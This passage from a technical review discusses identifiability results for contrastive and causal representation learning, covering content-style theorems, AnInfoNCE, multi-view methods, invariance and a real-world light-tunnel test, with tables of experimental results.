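To test real augmentations, the team extended the teapot images to seven object classes by adding a hare, a dragon, a cow, an armadillo, a horse and a head. They also made the factors depend on one another. An object's rotation, position and hue all depend on its class. Its position also depends on the spotlight's position, and its hue also depends on the two surrounding hues. Hares, for example, tend to match their surroundings in hue.

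The team trained a ResNet-18 with eight outputs on two kinds of image pairs. They made one kind with standard augmentations and the other by changing chosen latent factors directly, as Zimmermann and colleagues had done with the teapot. Object class never changes in either kind, so according to the theorem the network should always recover it as part of the content. The table, from the NeurIPS version of von Kügelgen and colleagues' paper, gives classification accuracy for class and nonlinear R² for the other factors. Random guessing among the seven classes would give an accuracy of 0.14.

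| How the pair differs | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
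| Latent hues changed | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Latent positions changed | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Latent positions and hues changed | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

Direct changes to the latent factors always preserved the class. Augmentations preserved it reliably only when the team combined crops with colour distortion, the combination that also works best on ImageNet photographs. With small crops alone, the encoder kept the background hue and almost nothing else.

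Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe such results as shortcuts. Two crops of the same image share a background colour, which is often enough to pick out the true partner from among the negative samples. The theorem rules this out because an encoder that ignores the class has less entropy than it could, but with a finite number of negatives the loss may not penalise this. They also note that augmented images fall outside the theorem's model. Colour distortion varies many colours in combination, whereas the renderer can only vary single hues. The distortion therefore introduces new factors, and the encoder may use whichever of these stay constant in place of the class. Augmentations also tend to change several factors in a correlated way, which may violate the third condition.

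"Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style" concludes that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content. The table doesn't support "only", because the learned representation also predicts the spotlight's position with an R² of 0.93, and that position was sampled independently of class. The object's position and rotation do depend on class, which could account for part of their scores.

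Even when the latents were changed directly, the representation did not preserve all the content. When only the hues changed, all three of the object's position coordinates were content, but one had an R² of only 0.15. In an earlier layer of the network, the same coordinate scored 0.88. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that the final layer drops content that isn't needed to distinguish an image's partner from a limited number of negatives. This would help to explain why practitioners get better results from earlier layers. Using the earlier layer did not fix the shortcuts, however, and with small crops its class accuracy was still only 0.20.

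The pattern was similar for Barlow Twins, which penalises correlations between outputs instead of using negative samples. On MPI3D-real, a set of over a million photographs of objects on a robotic arm, colour distortion again made colours harder to recover than positions. MPI3D-real is a weak test of whether shape survives, because even a supervised network could barely determine the object's shape from the original images.

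### Factors that change by different amounts

The split into content and style is all-or-nothing, while augmentations change factors by degrees. A blur softens edges slightly, and a crop can remove most of a scene. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, a project that Brendel conceived, give each factor its own rate of change. The factors again cover a sphere uniformly, and the pair distribution is

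$$p(\tilde{z}\mid z) \propto e^{-(\tilde{z}-z)^\top \Lambda\, (\tilde{z}-z)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the concentrations. A factor with a high concentration hardly changes and resembles content, and one with a low concentration resembles style. If all concentrations are equal, this is the von Mises-Fisher distribution of the rotation theorem.

Their loss, AnInfoNCE (anisotropic InfoNCE), replaces the similarity score with

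$$-(f(\tilde{x})-f(x))^\top \hat{\Lambda}\,(f(\tilde{x})-f(x)),$$

and training adjusts the diagonal matrix $\hat{\Lambda}$ together with the encoder. Theorem 3.1 states that at the global minimum $\hat{\Lambda}$ contains the true concentrations in some order, and that the recovery map is orthogonal and mixes only factors with equal concentrations. If all concentrations differ, each factor is recovered separately, up to order and sign.

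Unequal concentrations break the symmetry that previously made the rotation undetectable. If two factors have concentrations 5 and 25, the partners of a point form a cloud stretched along the first axis. An encoder that rotated the factors by 45 degrees would tilt the cloud, and a diagonal $\hat{\Lambda}$ can only describe clouds aligned with the axes.

The theorem of Rusak and colleagues requires finite concentrations. Exactly fixed content would need an infinite concentration, so, as they acknowledge, the theorem doesn't cover the setting of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which is a limiting case. The theorem also assumes that the factors are uniformly distributed on a sphere, which excludes the arbitrary dependence between factors that the content theorem allows.

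AnInfoNCE worked well when the pairs followed the model. Rusak and colleagues used a generative network trained on MNIST to produce handwritten digits from ten latent factors with concentrations between 5 and 50. AnInfoNCE reached a linear R² of 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for ordinary InfoNCE. In tests with only two concentrations, InfoNCE lost the more variable factors completely.

### The trade-off between recovery and accuracy

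The latent factors of photographs are unknown, so as a proxy, Rusak and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect from an image's representation which augmentations it had undergone, such as a change of brightness or hue. Chance accuracy is 50%, and high accuracy suggests that the representation retains style.

| Dataset | Loss | Augmentation readout | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 57.7% | 90.9% |
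| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 80.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 79.3% | 59.0% |

In the layers before the projector, AnInfoNCE's representations retained more information about the augmentations but were worse for classification. At the final output, ImageNet accuracy fell even more, from 57.7% to 26.7%.

Rusak and colleagues trace the trade-off to the augmentations by changing only the source of the pairs. On MNIST, with the encoder and training procedure fixed, AnInfoNCE recovered the factors perfectly and showed no trade-off when the generative network produced the pairs. When crops and blurs produced them, R² rose only from 0.34 with InfoNCE to 0.44 with AnInfoNCE, and class accuracy fell from 97% to 94%. On Causal3DIdent, AnInfoNCE likewise raised the nonlinear R² from 0.51 to 0.65 with augmented pairs but lowered class accuracy from 100% to 84%.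 When the pairs came from changing the latents directly, it raised R² from 0.24 to 0.94 and accuracy stayed at 100%, so retaining style doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

Rusak and colleagues describe several problems with augmented pairs. When they mapped augmented digits into the latent space of a generative network, the partners of an image did not form the assumed bell-shaped cloud, and along some dimensions they formed two separate clusters. No choice of $\hat{\Lambda}$ can describe such a distribution. Factors that barely change, such as an object's shape, have high concentrations. In simulations, high concentrations and higher-dimensional latent spaces both required larger batches, and Rusak and colleagues estimate that the 512 to 2,048 dimensions common in practice would require extremely large ones. Training and test images also differ because only the training images are augmented,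 and a classifier could tell them apart with about 99% accuracy.

These findings explain why the guarantee fails on photographs, but they explain less well why AnInfoNCE is less accurate than InfoNCE, since the augmentations violate InfoNCE's assumptions too. On Causal3DIdent, the trade-off disappeared when the team used a single type of augmentation. With small crops alone, for example, AnInfoNCE raised class accuracy from 14% to 37% and R² from 0.10 to 0.44. Rusak and colleagues suggest that a diagonal matrix is too simple to model several augmentations at once. But using only one is not a solution for photographs, since training with colour changes alone reduced class accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 48.6%.

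## What the results contribute to causal representation learning

Theorem 4.4 allows some latent factors to cause others, as an object's class influences its hue in Causal3DIdent. This assumption links the theorem to causal representation learning, which Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, define as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations. Older causal methods start from variables already chosen and measured. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) distinguishes causal discovery, which infers the causal graph among such variables, from causal reasoning, which uses a graph to predict the effects of actions. Causal representation learning starts from raw data such as pixels and must find both the variables and the graph.

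The graph matters when somebody acts on the system. For example, the number of storks predicts the birth rate across European countries, but importing storks would not raise it. Causal relations also tend to carry over to new settings. Schölkopf and colleagues compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both countries because the same physics produces it. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature, however, depends on each country's terrain.

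### Augmentation as a counterfactual

A structural causal model gives a rule for how each variable arises from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms are independent and stand for everything the model leaves unexplained. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable and leaves the other rules unchanged. A counterfactual also keeps every noise term at the value it had in one particular case. "Would exercise lower the rate of heart failure?" is a question about an intervention, while "Would this patient have avoided heart failure by exercising?" is a counterfactual question.

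Von Kügelgen and colleagues write the content-style case as

$$c := m_c(u_c), \qquad s := m_s(c, u_s), \qquad x = g(c, s),$$

where $u_c$ and $u_s$ are the noise terms. Content may influence style, but style does not influence content. They interpret an augmented image as the answer to a counterfactual question: what would this image have looked like if something had disturbed its style and all else had stayed equal? To answer it, one keeps $u_c$ and $u_s$, adds a random disturbance $u_A$ to the rule for style, and renders the scene again.

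Suppose the rule is $s := 0.5c + u_s$ and an image has $c = 2$ and $s = 1.3$, so $u_s = 0.3$. The augmentation changes the rule to $s := 0.5c + u_s + u_A$ and draws $u_A = -0.4$. The augmented image then has $c = 2$ and $\tilde{s} = 0.9$. An ordinary intervention would also draw new values for $u_c$ and $u_s$, producing an unrelated scene with different content.

The direction of the causal arrow matters for this reading. In Causal3DIdent, the background's hue influences the object's hue, so an intervention that changed the background's hue would also change the object's, and both would count as style. But the proof of Theorem 4.4 doesn't use the arrow. The theorem's premises concern only the distribution of the pairs, and the causal model is one explanation of why pairs might have that distribution.

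For real augmentations, this reading holds only if the same mixing function could have produced every altered image from the same content. A crop that enlarges a hare resembles a photograph from a shorter distance, so it qualifies if camera distance is one of the style factors. A crop that contains only background does not qualify, because if it counted as a photograph taken with the camera pointing away from the hare, a hare and a cow would give the same image and $g$ would not be invertible. Colour distortion qualifies only if some change in the lighting or the surfaces would alter the pixels in the same way. The theory models augmentations as changes to latent factors, while practitioners apply them to pixels, which Reizinger and colleagues list among the gaps between theory and practice.

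### What block-identifiability leaves undetermined

Suppose the content consists of two factors, $a := u_a$ and $b := a + u_b$, so that $a$ causes $b$. The representation $(a+b,\ a-b)$ determines both factors and contains nothing else, so it satisfies the definition of block-identifiability, just as $(a, b)$ does. But its outputs are misleading as causal variables. Raising $a$ by 1 also raises $b$ by 1, so the first output rises by 2 and the second stays the same. Raising $b$ alone changes both outputs.

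Minimising the loss of Theorem 4.4 makes the encoder's outputs uniform on the unit cube. They are therefore independent of each other even though $b$ depends on $a$, so a search for dependence between them would not reveal the causal link. The Darmois construction from the theorem's proof can start with either $a$ or $b$, and both resulting encoders have zero loss, so the loss can't distinguish $a \to b$ from $b \to a$.

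More content-preserving augmentations would not help, because they never change $a$ or $b$, but pairs of observations from before and after random, unknown interventions would. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that, under mild assumptions, such pairs make it possible to learn causal variables together with a causal model, which is impossible from observational pixels alone.

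Theorem 4.4 was still an advance on independent component analysis, which covers only causal graphs without arrows, where the latent variables are independent. Forks and knives, for example, tend to appear together, but a useful representation should separate them. Requiring independent outputs would rule out that representation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on what stays constant within a pair of views, though they recover the shared variables only as a block.

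The rotation theorem does not address causal dependence. Its factors are uniform on a sphere, so they depend on each other only through the vector's fixed length, and no set of axes stands out as the causal variables. The partner's factors also scatter evenly around the original ones, whereas in a causal system a change in a cause would shift its effects in a particular direction. The version by Matthes and colleagues allows correlated factors but recovers them only up to an affine map, which can still mix causes with effects.

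### Captions and partial views

Later theorems keep the idea of aligning what observations share and change the kind of observation. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, replace the second image with another type of data, such as a caption. The two observations are

$$x_1 = g_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = g_2(c, \tilde{s}, m_2),$$

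with separate mixing functions and private factors $m_1$ and $m_2$, such as the camera angle and the choice of words. The added information is which caption belongs to which image. Each type of data gets its own encoder, and at the minimum of a symmetric version of the loss both encoders block-identify the shared content. This setting avoids the problem with edited pixels, since the caption doesn't have to be something the image renderer could produce.

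Daunhawer and colleagues tested the theorem on rendered scenes with generated captions. The encoders captured the shared content, the object's shape and position, once they had at least three or four outputs. With more outputs they also kept the object's colour, which the captions described only loosely. The text encoder also retained some of the phrasing, even though phrasing is private to the text. A classifier could identify it with 48% to 80% accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, while the theorem assumes continuous factors.

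The content must still match exactly, which is demanding. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, recall a 1973 result of Gács and Körner about quantities that two observers can each compute exactly from their own data, both getting the same value. For most distributions of practical interest, no such quantity exists, apart from constants. For example, if two thermometers with independent Gaussian errors measure the same temperature, no calculation on one reading always gives the same answer as a calculation on the other, unless the answer is a constant. So if captions are slightly unreliable, there may be no content in the theorem's strict sense. In the experiments of Daunhawer and colleagues, however, encoders with spare capacity also kept factors that were only partly shared, so the requirement may be less strict in practice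 than in the theorem.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, allow any number of views, each of which depends on only some of the factors. Their illustration is a patient who has an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test. The content of a set of views is whatever all of them share, so different sets reveal different blocks. In their main example, six factors produce four views:

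| View | Factors it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Yao and colleagues prove that the overlap of two recovered blocks of factors is itself recoverable. In an example with four views, views 1 and 2 share factors 1, 2, 3 and 5, while views 1 and 3 share factors 1, 2, 3 and 4, so factors 1, 2 and 3 can be recovered as a block. All four views share factors 1 and 2, and factor 3 can be separated from these two only if it is independent of them. No overlap separates factors 1 and 2 from each other, because every view contains both.

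The added information is which views belong together. If the views overlap in enough different ways, each factor can be identified separately, up to an invertible function. Even then, finding the causal graph requires a further assumption about how causes act, for instance that each effect is a nonlinear function of its causes plus noise.

One encoder per view is enough to recover all the blocks. Maximising entropy pushes outputs towards a uniform distribution, in which they are independent, so Yao and colleagues apply an auxiliary function to the encoder's output and maximise the entropy of the result. The encoder's output itself can then reflect dependent factors. In an experiment on 3DIdent, their method scored 0.30 on a measure of how well the outputs separate individual factors, compared with 0.09 for an earlier method based on reconstructing images. A perfect score is 1, so most of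 the separation the theory predicts was missing.

### Invariance without causality

Observations can also share something weaker than exact values. For example, an intervention on one variable leaves the distributions of all variables it doesn't influence unchanged, even if no two samples match. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, prove a theorem that covers both cases. The user must know which datasets or observations share a property, and the encoder must preserve that property and keep all the information in the factors that have it. If also no function that involves other factors has the same property, the encoder block-identifies the invariant factors. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues is the special case in which the shared property is the exact value, and one of 30 earlier results the general theorem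 covers. The varying factors remain unidentifiable in general, but an invertible encoder can recover them if they are independent of the invariant ones.

Yao and colleagues tested whether the invariance has to come from a real intervention by simulating three variables with $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$. They gave $z_2$ a new distribution but let $z_3$ keep responding to the old values of $z_2$. This makes no causal sense, because $z_2$ causes $z_3$ and changing it should affect $z_3$. But the distributions of $z_1$ and $z_3$ stayed the same, and the encoder recovered both variables with R² scores of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.07 for $z_2$. They conclude that finding the variables requires invariance, which need not be causal, while finding the graph requires causal assumptions. By this account, the counterfactual reading of augmentation is optional, and Theorem 4.4 contributes a way to find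 a group of variables.

Invariance can still help with causal questions. Yao and colleagues used videos of ants to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. They trained a classifier on labelled frames and penalised differences in its error between experiments. In one setup, this reduced the bias of the estimated effect from 100% of the true effect to 20%.

### A test on a physical system

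Most tests of these methods use simulated data that fit the method's own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a real optical experiment instead. Its light tunnel has a lamp with red, green and blue LEDs, two rotating polarisers, a camera and several sensors. The five causes are the three LED settings and the two polariser angles. The brightness at the camera depends on the difference between the angles, and reflections from the polariser frames reveal each angle separately, so the image determines all five causes.

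The experimenters drew the inputs from an artificial causal model, so the experiment tests the assumptions about the mixing function but not those about causal relations in nature. They also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to separate the effects of real-world noise from other problems.

They tried three methods. Contrastive CRL (Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) compares data from interventions on single variables. CITRIS (Lippe and colleagues, 2022) uses time series with known intervention targets. The third, the multi-view method of Yao and colleagues, builds directly on the content theorem.

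| Method | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL | MCC 28.5%, 7.6 errors in the graph | MCC 89.1%, 2.0 errors in the graph |
| Multi-view | LED settings recovered, polariser angles not | About the same |
| CITRIS | R² 0.09 for the matching factor | R² 0.12 for the matching factor |

Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure of contrastive CRL to noise, since the method assumes a deterministic mixing function and worked fairly well on the simulator. They could not trace the other two failures to a single cause. After a large search over training settings, they concluded that unmet assumptions and poor optimisation probably both played a part. After discussions with Locatello, who co-authored both the content theorem and the multi-view method, they revised the paper to clarify that the images determine the causes and to correct a statement about the R² score.

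The multi-view test narrows down the problem. When the team paired the images with readings from an angle sensor, the shared content was a single polariser angle, which the sensor measured almost exactly. The sensor's encoder learned to encode the angle, but the image encoder did not. The image encoder had enough capacity, because a network with the same architecture could predict the angles from images when trained with labels. Noise can't be the main reason either, because the method did no better on the simulator.

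None of this contradicts the theorems, which apply only when their premises hold. For contrastive CRL, the premise that failed was the noise-free mixing function. For the multi-view method, the suspect premises are that training reaches the global minimum and that the data are unlimited. The team had 60,000 observations and specified which outputs to align, which should have made the task easier. The method did recover the LED settings from images paired with light-sensor readings, even though different settings can produce similar readings, which violates the theorem's invertibility premise. In this experiment, then, whether the data met the theorem's conditions was a poor predictor of whether the method worked.
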